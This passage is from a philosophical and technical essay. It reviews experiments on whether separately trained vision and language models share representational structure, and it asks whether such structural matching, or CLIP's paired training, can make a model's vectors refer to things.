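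Li and colleagues see their result as a reply to Bender and Koller's test about jumping dogs, in which nothing links the text to the photos. If the two spaces have similar structure, a simple map could connect them. But fitting that map requires known pairs, at least a few hundred in these experiments, and Bender and Koller's test includes none. Li and colleagues also tried existing algorithms that need no pairs, and all failed.

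### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalize from findings like these. They propose that neural networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large models increasingly recover the world that produces them.

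"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. A model that has to solve many tasks has fewer workable solutions to choose from. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution. Training also favours simple solutions over complicated ones.

They also give a mathematical argument, which uses the same quantity as CLIP's ideal scores, pointwise mutual information, but within one modality. Suppose a vision model learns which pictures tend to occur close together in time, and a language model learns the same about texts. If each event in the world produces exactly one picture and one text, and no two events produce the same ones, then for any events *a* and *b*

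$$\ln\frac{p(x_a,x_b)}{p(x_a)\,p(x_b)} = \ln\frac{p(y_a,y_b)}{p(y_a)\,p(y_b)}$$

where $x_a$ is the picture of event *a* and $y_a$ is the text. Both models would then learn the same table of similarities without ever receiving a pair.

Real captions are far from meeting this condition, since "a dog" fits millions of pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that, conversely, no picture conveys a belief in the freedom of speech. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

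Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The highest share was about 0.16, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

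If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the case that CLIP's paired data do something special. Huh and colleagues infer that a language model would get some grounding in vision without image-text pairs, and that the main benefit of pairs could be faster learning.

### Matching without any pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, came closer to Bender and Koller's conditions. For a set of classes, they measured the distances between the average image vectors in a vision model and the distances between the class names in a language model. They then looked for the assignment $\pi$ of pictures to names that makes the two sets of distances most alike:

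$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\left(X_{ij}-Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

$X_{ij}$ is the distance between image classes *i* and *j*, and $Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$ is the distance between the names assigned to them. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. In the best cases, the selected assignment matched all ten classes to their correct names.

That experiment still used labels to sort the photographs into classes. In a stricter one, the program grouped the unlabelled photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, into ten clusters, then matched the clusters to ten class names. With DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or captions, the program gave 51.1 per cent of the photographs the right name, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

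Some of this agreement could be very coarse. CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so a program that could tell animals from vehicles but guessed within each group would average 20 per cent. The best of the six model combinations needs finer distinctions than that, but the weakest reached 26.8 per cent, and DINOv2 fell to 37.3 per cent with a different language model.

For larger sets of classes, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to select classes on which the two models agreed well. The results on these sets therefore show that well-matched groups of classes exist, but not that a program could find them without knowing the correct pairing. Even with this selection, accuracy fell as the sets grew. Checking every assignment also becomes impossible, and their faster method is too slow for sets much larger than a hundred classes.

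They also found that some of the agreement comes from the photographs themselves rather than from learned concepts. Shuffling the captions among the pictures lowered agreement. It did so even when they replaced the vision model with an untrained network or the raw pixel values, although agreement was then lower to begin with. They attribute this to similar colours in photographs of related things, such as the green landscapes behind many animals.

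### Fewer shared neighbours among more items

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement that Huh and colleagues found would survive in a larger collection. For *n* items, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$ is the set of *k* items whose images are closest to the image of item *i*, and $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$ is the same for captions. Suppose the three nearest images to a dog photo show a wolf, a fox and a cat, while the three nearest captions are about a wolf, a cat and a leash. The lists share two items, so the dog photo scores 2/3. A score of 1 means that the two lists match for every item. Two unrelated models would score about *k*/*n*.

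In a small collection, two models can agree on an item's nearest neighbours because there are few close matches. If only three other items show dogs, both models will probably list all three as neighbours of a dog photo. In a larger collection, each model finds closer neighbours by its own measure of similarity, and the two may find different but reasonable ones. For a photo of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make.

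Koepke and colleagues kept *k* fixed and enlarged the collection in which the models search for neighbours. They compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama:

| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Score with ten neighbours | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Score with one neighbour | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Chance with ten neighbours | 0.0098 | 0.0000007 |

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, so the two spaces are clearly related. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every scale. When they set *k* to one hundredth of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. With 15 million items, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours, which tests whether two models sort things into similar broad categories. The original test, with ten neighbours out of 1,024, also used about one hundredth of the items.

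A stricter test might lower every score, so the researchers also compared models of the same modality. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Agreement between images and text fell even when the researchers chose new layers for each collection size or used other models. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew.

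The link with language-model strength also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer than the ones Huh and colleagues used. When they measured strength by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models did not follow the earlier trend, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The old trend line predicted this agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did. It predicted better when they measured strength by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In a collection of a million items, the trend disappeared when they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours and returned when they compared its nearest 10,000, one hundredth of the collection.

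In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues added several captions per image, or several images per caption. Agreement fell even though the models were unchanged, which counts against the score more than against the hypothesis. They treat the drop as a limitation of the score, which works best when each image has exactly one caption.

### Broad categories and finer distinctions

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Their main evidence comes from ImageNet photographs with long generated captions. They first measured the agreement between two vision models to find out how much agreement they could reasonably expect.

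Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent as high as agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, which depends mostly on the strongest directions of variation. It was only 51 to 58 per cent as high when measured with RSA, which takes in the whole ordering of distances. When each space was rebuilt from just its strongest directions, agreement was highest with three directions, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Models of the same modality agree on these weaker directions, so they are not just noise.

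One of their results fits this conclusion less well. When they compared only pictures within the same class, agreement between vision and language was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between vision models. For class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 reached by the least similar vision models. By this measure, vision and language agree about as well on differences within a class as on differences between classes. A more accurate conclusion is that they partly share fine structure, but too loosely to pick the same few neighbours out of millions.

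### Replies from defenders

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) had already questioned the measurements for a different reason in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Raw similarity scores depend on a network's width and depth, so they can rise with model size even if the models do not agree any better. A calibrated score corrects for this by subtracting the similarity expected without any real correspondence, which one can estimate by shuffling the captions among the images and measuring again. The calibration also corrects for picking the best of many layer combinations.

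After calibration, most of the evidence for growing similarity between whole spaces disappeared, but agreement on nearest neighbours remained. Given this result, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the reported convergence may be spurious correlation. Koepke and colleagues reply that the remaining agreement is also coarse, because Gröger and colleagues used neighbourhoods of about 1% of the collection. They add that the short captions in that study limited how much agreement could be found.

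Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) give the most direct defence of the link between a language model's strength and its agreement with vision models, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They tested 21 language models against DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and found that the correlation between a model's knowledge-test score and its agreement with vision depended heavily on the captions. It was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a dataset with long captions written by people. When they shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so clean and informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement, which makes sense if the language and vision models share knowledge about things that pictures show.

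This is a good reply to the claim that the trend has stopped, but it does not address the lack of agreement on details. Herbst and colleagues also compared each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so their test measures agreement on the same broad categories.

They also made a comparison with CLIP. On two datasets, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. Two models of the same modality scored about 0.5. CLIP's low score is less surprising given that its loss never compares two images or two texts. The comparison is not controlled, because the language models were much larger than CLIP's text encoder, which can't process a long caption in one piece.

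In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) defend the hypothesis theoretically. They study a method that learns from pairs of inputs within one modality, such as two texts that describe the same situation. They argue that if the pairs in each modality relate the same states of the world, the two training problems are the same problem in different coordinates, and their solutions differ only by a rotation. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes one such proof.

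Their experiments are useful whether or not the proof holds. A small text model trained with this method reached an alignment score of 0.184 with vision models, compared with 0.154 for a language model several hundred times its size. So the training method can matter more than scale. But the small model learned from texts that accompany images on the web, which are more likely than most text to describe what a camera records.

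### Carrying a word vector into another model

All these measurements compare vectors without checking whether the similarity affects what a model does. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* by moving vectors from one model to another. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained only on text, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. For each word, they calculated the direction inside each model that most increases the model's tendency to output that word. They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions using 1,446 words, leaving out the words they planned to test.

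In one example, they took Llama's direction for "elephant", subtracted its direction for "dog", rotated the result and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal representation of a dog photo. Qwen3-VL then answered that the photo showed an elephant. When they used a picture with a dog in each half and edited the representation of only one half, the answer changed for that half alone in 92 per cent of tests. The method worked every time with Qwen3-VL's own directions and never with a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

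This is strong evidence that the rotated direction carries the right meaning for Qwen3-VL, because it affects the answer about one object in one place. It is much weaker evidence about models trained apart, because Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so its visual representations already have to work with words. Simple word vectors built from co-occurrence in text, which contain far less information than a large language model, also changed the answer for whole images about half the time, compared with an average of 87 per cent for Llama and the other language models.

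Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers that had never processed text and that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 numbered classes. A rotated direction from a language model raised the score of the right class only 23 per cent as much as the classifier's own direction did. From classifier to language model, the figure was 20 per cent. About two thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related classes. Here too, the models match better on the general category than on the exact class.

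The method did not work for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels. Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to each and still found less agreement with language models than in a comparison using random layers. The internal vectors of these vision models do agree with those of language models when compared directly. Agreement in the directions that control a model's output seems to require training to produce words or named classes.

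### Whether the models converge on language

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, accept that models converge but propose that they converge on the structure of language. Most similarity measures give the same result whichever model comes first, so they can't indicate a direction of convergence. To detect direction, Zhang and colleagues used a measure that takes an item, finds its nearest neighbours in one space, then finds the neighbours of those neighbours in the other space, and checks whether the original item is among them.

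The search succeeded 57.7 per cent of the time when it began in the language space and returned through the vision space, and 56.6 per cent in the opposite order. The researchers interpret this as vision moving towards language. The difference is tiny but fairly consistent, appearing in 83 per cent of 638 model pairs.

The interpretation has two problems. First, their own simulations show that a difference in how tightly the vectors are packed is enough to produce the asymmetry, and language vectors are among the most tightly packed. Second, the measure describes finished models, so it cannot show that vision models moved toward language. If they were approaching language as they became more capable, one would expect the asymmetry to change with model size, but Zhang and colleagues found no such change across models from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters.

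### The world or the people who recorded it

Together, these experiments support a partial structural match between vision and language models trained apart. The match is well above chance, strongest for broad categories of visible things, and sometimes good enough to match ten classes without any paired examples. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that the models are converging on one representation, because vision and language models differ in details that models of the same modality share.

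People made the data for both kinds of model, so similarities between the models could come from people's choices as well as from the world. Li and colleagues overlook this when they argue that the world is the only thing the models have in common and must therefore explain any similarity. People photograph dogs, weddings and food, usually with the subject near the middle, and they write about the same things. They also choose which differences to name. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words, so a network trained to sort photographs into those classes learns distinctions already present in English.

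*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models share a structure but rejects the conclusion that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure could instead come from the algorithms that produce the vectors, the way human brains process information or the environments people live in. Huh and colleagues also concede that researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds would work.

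The results suggest some human influence on this similarity. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the vision model that matched language best had learned from ImageNet's labels. But labels can't be the whole explanation, because MAE, which learns without them by filling in hidden parts of images, still placed the right word among the nearest 100 for about 55 per cent of concepts. DINOv2 also learned without labels, but both models were trained on photographs that people had taken and selected.

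Human choices and the structure of the world are partly compatible explanations for the similarity between the models. English has a word for dogs partly because dogs resemble one another in ways that a camera also records. Huh and colleagues calculated how often colours occur together in images and compared the result with how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched the arrangement people perceive, with similar colours close together. Although people chose what to photograph, they did not decide which shades would appear next to each other on a leaf.

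None of these experiments separates the two explanations. One could train a vision model on images that nobody framed or selected, for example from cameras attached to animals or left running outdoors, and measure its agreement with a language model on the same test items. If the broad categories still matched, human selection of the photographs would be a poor explanation. However, people would still have written the text and chosen the test items.

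## Whether matching structure fixes what a word refers to

Even if vision and language models matched perfectly, the match might not make the language model's words refer to things. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who also worked on the experiments by Li and colleagues, thinks it could make them refer.

1. A program can map a language model's word vectors onto a vision model's vectors by their structure alone.
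2. The vision model's vectors stand for objects.
3. So the mapping ties the words to objects.

Søgaard imagines a radio that receives a talk station and has a camera with a single pixel. A program in the radio learns from the contexts in which speakers use colour words that "violet" is closely related to "purple" and that "yellow" differs from "turquoise". The camera records actual colours. If the words and the colours have the same arrangement, the program can work out which word goes with which colour without anyone pointing at a colour and naming it.

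He expects such matches because people tend to use words together when the things the words refer to occur together. Someone describing a hike is likely to mention a mountain, a trail and camping. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* adopts this explanation.

Søgaard's own experiment doesn't fully test premise 1, because he fitted the map using known pairs of images and words, as Li and colleagues later did. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten classes blind, which is closer to what he needs. There is also evidence from translation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes programs that align the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. For English and Spanish, they do about as well as programs that use one. But both sides of that match are texts by people who lead fairly similar lives.

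### Three words and three objects

Suppose a language model has vectors for "dog", "wolf" and "teapot", and a vision model has sorted photographs of these things into three unlabelled groups. A program has to assign each word to a group using only the distances between the words and the distances between the groups. If the two sets of distances match exactly, the number of assignments that fit depends on how symmetrical the arrangement is.

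| Arrangement | "dog" to "wolf" | "dog" to "teapot" | "wolf" to "teapot" | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Two distances equal | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| All distances different | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

When all the distances are equal, the structure can't determine which word goes with which image. When dogs and wolves are close to each other and equally far from teapots, the program can identify the teapots but may swap the dogs and the wolves. Søgaard makes an exception for colour words that are all equally far apart, but less regular arrangements can also allow more than one matching. Six hues spaced evenly around a circle can be matched to their names in twelve ways, because rotating or flipping the circle preserves the distances.

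Real spaces are rarely this regular, but they also don't match exactly. Suppose the words have the distances in the last row, and the distances between the photos are 2 for dogs and wolves, 6.6 for dogs and teapots, and 6.4 for wolves and teapots. For the correct assignment, the squared differences add up to 0.72. Swapping dogs and wolves lowers the sum to 0.32, so the program would choose the wrong assignment.

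More words can help, because three words have only three distances between them, while twenty have 190. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reviews work by Roads and Love, who found that the signal for the right mapping became stronger as they added concepts. Finding that mapping is a separate problem, which gets harder as the number of concepts grows.

A few known word-image pairs also help. The same review describes Aho and colleagues' model of early word learning, which starts with some words already linked to images. Given two new words and two new images, it chooses the pairing that best fits the concepts it already has. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

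So premise 1 is plausible for some sets of words and false for others, though it might hold for more sets with better models. But even a unique match would only connect word vectors to image vectors.

### Any collection can have the right structure

The conclusion also depends on the image vectors standing for dogs, wolves and teapots. One argument is that they do because they share the structure of the things themselves, since dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble teapots. The mathematician Max Newman published an objection to this kind of reasoning in 1928.

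Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, criticizes Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman defines two collections as having the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of those who know each other. The diagram then has the same structure as the group, though the people don't have to look like dots and knowing someone doesn't have to resemble a line.

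This makes sameness of structure very easy to achieve. We could invent a relation called "distance*" that puts a spoon 2 from the Moon and 6 from Belgium, and the Moon 7 from Belgium. The spoon, the Moon and Belgium would then have the same structure as "dog", "wolf" and "teapot". We could do the same with any collection with the right number of members. Newman concludes that if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

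Newman anticipates the objection that "distance*" isn't a real relation because it is only a list of pairs. Suppose the required structure links one thing to each of three others, and we name the four things *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has exactly that structure, and it is more than a list, though it is trivial. Newman thinks that insisting on *important* relations doesn't help, because we can't compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect. He allows that structure is informative if we know the relation directly, and suggests nearness in space and time as an example.

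Some later philosophers think the objection proves less than this. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) argues that Newman does not show that claims about structure are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only how many objects there are, while on the second we also know how they are related, but not which objects they are. The second reading leaves us with a good deal of knowledge, but it doesn't help Søgaard, because reference depends on which objects they are.

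Newman's objection does not affect premise 1, because the distances inside two trained models are specific relations that researchers can measure, and the two sets of distances might not have matched. The objection applies when someone uses shared structure to link the vision model's vectors to animals and teapots, since those vectors also share a structure with the spoon, the Moon and Belgium.

### The same truths with different referents

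The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar result for whole languages. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises the simplest version, which permutes the objects of the world so that "cat" might apply to cherries. In a small world with a dog called Rex, a wolf called Luna and one teapot, this could mean shifting every referent along by one place and adjusting the predicates to match.

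| Expression | Usual referent | New referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Luna |
| "Luna" | Luna | The teapot |
| "The teapot" | The teapot | Rex |
| "is furry" | Rex and Luna | Luna and the teapot |

"Rex is furry" is true on both interpretations. On the new one, the name refers to Luna, and Luna is among the things to which "is furry" now applies. "The teapot is furry" is false on both. In general, if $I$ gives the usual referents and $\pi$ is the permutation, then for any name *a* and predicate *F*

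$$I(a)\in I(F)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \pi(I(a))\in \pi(I(F))$$

The same adjustment works for relations such as "is bigger than", and so for every sentence built from these parts. Putnam also gave examples in which a sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation.

A language model's vectors and output would therefore stay the same if "dog" referred to teapots, provided the referents of all the other words changed to match. Adding more true sentences to the training data wouldn't settle what "dog" refers to, because those sentences would also stay true after the change.

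Putnam did not accept that reference is this indeterminate. He was arguing against a kind of realism about the world and truth. Most readers agree that something must be wrong with the conclusion, and Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) explains what he thinks is wrong with it.

Lewis starts with a detective who uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever did certain things. Several names can get their referents together this way, for example if the detective thinks Jack had an accomplice called Jill. But this method only works if the words in the description already refer to something. If someone tries to introduce *all* words at once, letting them refer to whatever makes the whole theory true, almost any world provides countless sets of referents that would do so.

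Søgaard's argument has the same strength and limit. Matching can pass reference on to a whole family of words, but only if the vision model's vectors already refer to things. Otherwise, it connects one set of uninterpreted vectors to another.

### Relations that nature or use picks out

Lewis concludes that something besides the truth of our theories must constrain reference. Many philosophers would say the constraint is causal, so "dog" refers to dogs because dogs caused people's uses of the word. Putnam replied that a causal theory is just more theory, whose words are equally open to reinterpretation. Lewis answers that the interpretation must *conform* to the constraint, not merely make a statement of it true. A language model that learns the sentence "'dog' refers to the animals that cause people to say 'dog'" has only acquired one more sentence, which doesn't settle whether dogs actually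 stand in the right causal relation to its vectors.

Lewis himself prefers a constraint on the referents. He thinks some classes of things follow real similarities in nature, while most are arbitrary collections. He gives the example of an object made of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. We can refer to such an object, but it is a poor candidate for a word's referent, and the best overall interpretation avoids such candidates where possible. This is close to the appeal to importance that Newman rejected.

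Structure and naturalness together can constrain reference more than either does alone. Dogs and wolves are both natural classes, so naturalness alone wouldn't stop us from swapping the referents of "dog" and "wolf". But "pet", "kennel" and "leash" would also need new referents to keep the same sentences true, and many of those would be odd collections. The more words a language has, the harder it is to reassign their referents without producing odd collections.

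Another reply is based on how a system uses its structure. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation roughly as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish some task. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a detailed version with three conditions. The system's processing must respond systematically to the relation between its internal states, the corresponding relation in the world must matter for what the system does, and the correspondence must help explain how the system succeeds.

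His main example is navigation in rats. Some cells in a rat's brain each respond to a particular place. As the rat learns, cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another, and the rat uses these links to find short routes to food. The links correspond to nearness on the ground, and the rat would often go the wrong way if they didn't. Nothing relies on my spoon-and-Moon relation in this way.

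Shea holds that the relations between honeybee dances, by contrast, represent nothing, because a bee that follows one dance doesn't compare it with others. This is so even though each returning bee's dance indicates the direction of nectar, and different dances correspond to different directions in an orderly way.

Like the bees, CLIP doesn't use the relations among its own signals. When it labels a photograph, it uses the cosine between the photograph's vector and each text's vector, and never calculates how far "dog" is from "wolf". By Shea's test, the nearness of those two text vectors therefore represents nothing in that task, however well it matches the similarity of the animals. CLIP does use the relation between an image vector and a text vector, but that relation corresponds most directly to how often people put such pictures and texts together. A language model may do better on the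 first requirement, since its later layers probably process words with similar vectors in similar ways. It is less clear whether relations among animals, rather than relations among texts, matter for its task.

Shea's account adds a good deal to matching, mostly by appealing to use and its history. In most of his examples, something other than structure also fixes what the individual states stand for. The rat's cells respond to places, and the names on a map refer to towns by convention. Once those names are in place, an unlabelled dot on the map can stand for a particular spot because of its position relative to London. Shea allows that structure might sometimes fix the objects and their relations together. Artiga doubts that structural representation, on any interpretation of the term, can play the theoretical role its defenders want.

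### Contaminated matches and pictures of dragons

In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz replies directly to Søgaard's proposal with three objections. The first is that the methods for aligning the spaces introduce "semantic contamination". The second is that structural resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The third is that the vectors lack the right historical and normative relations to the things they supposedly refer to.

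The contamination objection is clearest for maps fitted on known pairs, because whoever chose the pairs already knew what the words meant. It is weaker against blind matching, though that also depends on people's knowledge. In the experiment on unlabelled photographs, the researchers supplied the ten class names and knew that they fitted the pictures. But contamination can't be a decisive objection by itself, because children also learn words from people who already know them, and nobody concludes that the children's words don't refer.

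The objection about resemblance seems stronger, and an example from *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* supports it. The vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons should also get vectors near those for pictures of serpents and monsters. The match could be as good as the one for dogs, yet there are no dragons for the word to refer to. The paper uses the example to argue that shared structure need not reflect the fundamental structure of reality, but it counts equally against the idea that matching structure is enough to give a word a referent.

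The paper offers a causal account in place of the Platonic reading. For example, one person photographs a dog and another describes the same dog as they both look at it. The photograph and the description become training data for separate models, whose vectors end up with similar structure because the data came from the same scene and from people's experience of it. On this account, the representations are about the dog because it was involved in producing them. The shared structure is a further effect of that history and evidence for it, much as similar testimony from two witnesses is evidence that they saw the same event.

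The account is only a sketch, and much depends on what counts as being caused "in the right way". It also changes Søgaard's argument considerably. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* suggests that Bender and Koller's octopus could use a camera to learn what the islanders' words refer to by finding a map between its image vectors and their language. But according to the paper, this works only if the octopus already knows what the vectors in one of the two spaces refer to.

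### Meaning that consists in relations

Meaning may include more than reference, and structure more plausibly determines those other parts than it determines reference. Li and colleagues list Piantadosi and Hill (2022) among researchers who think that language models have inferential meaning but not referential meaning. Inferential meaning concerns what follows from what and is a form of relational grounding. On a conceptual-role view, a concept's meaning comes from its place in a network of inferences.

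This works well for many words. The words "and" and "if" don't seem to refer to anything, and someone who can reason correctly with them has arguably learned what they mean. "Checkmate" depends far more on the rules of chess than on what a chessboard looks like. For such words, the relations a language model learns between words could supply most of the meaning, and matching them to pictures would add little.

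The view has more trouble with words for natural things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* describes Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the stuff people there call "water" is a different substance, XYZ. The word has the same role on both planets, yet on Putnam's view it refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there. Photographs of lakes could also be identical on both planets, so a CLIP model trained on Twin Earth could have the same vectors as ours. Some philosophers, such as Frank Jackson, reject the theory of meaning behind Putnam's conclusion. A defender of conceptual roles can also accept the conclusion and say that role is one part of meaning and reference another. That seems the more attractive option, but it means giving up the hope that structure alone will supply both.

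### What CLIP's pairs add

CLIP learns which words go with which pictures from the pairs in its training data, so it doesn't need to rely on matching structure. In the example with three equal distances, one known pair reduces the six possible assignments to two, and a second leaves only one. CLIP can therefore match pictures with captions even if its text vectors are arranged differently from its image vectors, as Schrodi and colleagues found they are.

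This makes CLIP's link between words and pictures much more secure than the one Søgaard describes, but both links connect word vectors to image vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a language model's situation to being stuck on a "carousel of numbers", and image vectors are also numbers. Putnam's permutation still applies, because every cosine stays the same if we reinterpret the vector for "a dog" and the vectors of all the dog photos as being about teapots, and reinterpret the other vectors to match.

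The reinterpretation is absurd because light from dogs, not teapots, produced those photographs. That is a fact about where the image vectors came from, and the distances between the vectors would be the same if they had come from something else.

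## Whether learning to match captions makes a vector refer to things

If a state refers to whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken. That is a problem for this simple theory of reference, which CLIP's dog photos suggest because light from dogs produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who usually believes "there is a cat" because of a cat, but one day believes it because of a small fox. If her belief is about whatever causes it, it is about cats or small foxes, and she was right about the fox. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because every apparent error adds another "or" to what the state is about.

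*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises the same problem for neural states that respond to Halle Berry. If an impersonator triggers one of these states, we want to call that an error. But the state carries just as much information about "Halle Berry or an impersonator" as about Halle Berry, so information alone gives us no reason to call it one. The same problem arises when CLIP classifies an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod.

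### A frog and a pellet

Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea add the requirement about history that Coelho Mollo and Millière also use. On this view, a state represents something only if evolution, learning or training kept it *because* of the information it carries. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected it for doing so, so it represents nothing.

Millikan's theory allows for error. When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's view, its visual system produces a signal and its tongue darts out. This mechanism survived because it helped frogs catch food and leave descendants, so on Millikan's theory the signal is about food. If a small dark pellet flies past and sets off the same signal, the frog has made a mistake.

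Karen Neander concludes instead that the frog's signal is about something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eye can't detect nutrition and so can't have been selected for responding to it. On her theory, the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still make errors. For example, a frog with brain damage may snap at an experimenter's hand. Theories based on selection therefore allow for error but disagree about which cases are errors, and the same disagreement affects CLIP.

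### Why CLIP might not qualify

Coelho Mollo and Millière think CLIP meets the information requirement. Dogs affect the photographs people take and the captions they write, and both affect CLIP's vectors. Dogs therefore affect CLIP through people, but many things affect a person's thoughts through other people too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others.

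Coelho Mollo and Millière's doubts about CLIP concern what its training selects for. The training rewards the encoders for matching a picture with the caption that came with it, without checking whether the caption is true. In the 2023 version of their paper, they found no obvious way for such training to give CLIP a function that involves the world, and concluded that models like it fail to achieve referential grounding. In the 2025 revision, they more cautiously call it doubtful that such models achieve it. In a 2026 blog post, they add that image input is not enough by itself, because without suitable training a model's states may represent only "patterns in pixel space".

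They are more optimistic about some models that learned only from text. After learning to predict text, a chatbot usually goes through a further round of training called fine-tuning. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question, partly by whether they are true, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer they ranked higher. The ranking of an answer about dogs therefore depends partly on what dogs are like. Internal states that help produce true answers about dogs persist because they carry information about dogs, which meets the selection requirement. So a chatbot that has never processed a picture may refer to dogs even if CLIP, which was trained on photos of them, does not.

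In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that language models have contentful mental states, with or without fine-tuning. The appeal to fine-tuning looks weak, because learning to predict text has already built most of a model's internal states, and it seems odd that later training on rankings could make an existing state start referring to dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account offers an answer, because it covers why a state persists as well as how it arose. Similarly, evolution once selected the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but flippers no longer have that function. This reply works for states that fine-tuning would have changed if they had led to false answers. It is less convincing for states that no question ever tested, such as one about an obscure beetle.

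Grindrod proposes that a model's words get their meaning from the language they belong to, which existed before the model did. The output could then be meaningful even if nothing inside the model refers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* discusses Steffen Koch's related view that names in the output refer through chains of communication leading back to the people who wrote the training data. The essay rejects this account but holds that the intentions behind a model's design can give its output a derivative kind of reference.

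Neither proposal gives much reason to think that CLIP's vectors refer to things, because CLIP doesn't generate text. Its users write the labels, and "a photo of a dog" already refers to dogs before the text encoder turns it into a vector.

### Pairing and truth

The case against CLIP relies on a difference between rewarding correct pairs and rewarding truth. Some invented examples show that rewarding one does not always reward the other.

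| Photograph | Caption | Effect of training on the score | Is the caption true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | "our spaniel", from the same pair | Raises it | Yes |
| Wolf | "a husky", from the same pair | Raises it | No |
| Spaniel | "a dog", from another pair | Lowers it | Yes |
| Spaniel | "antique teapot", from another pair | Lowers it | No |

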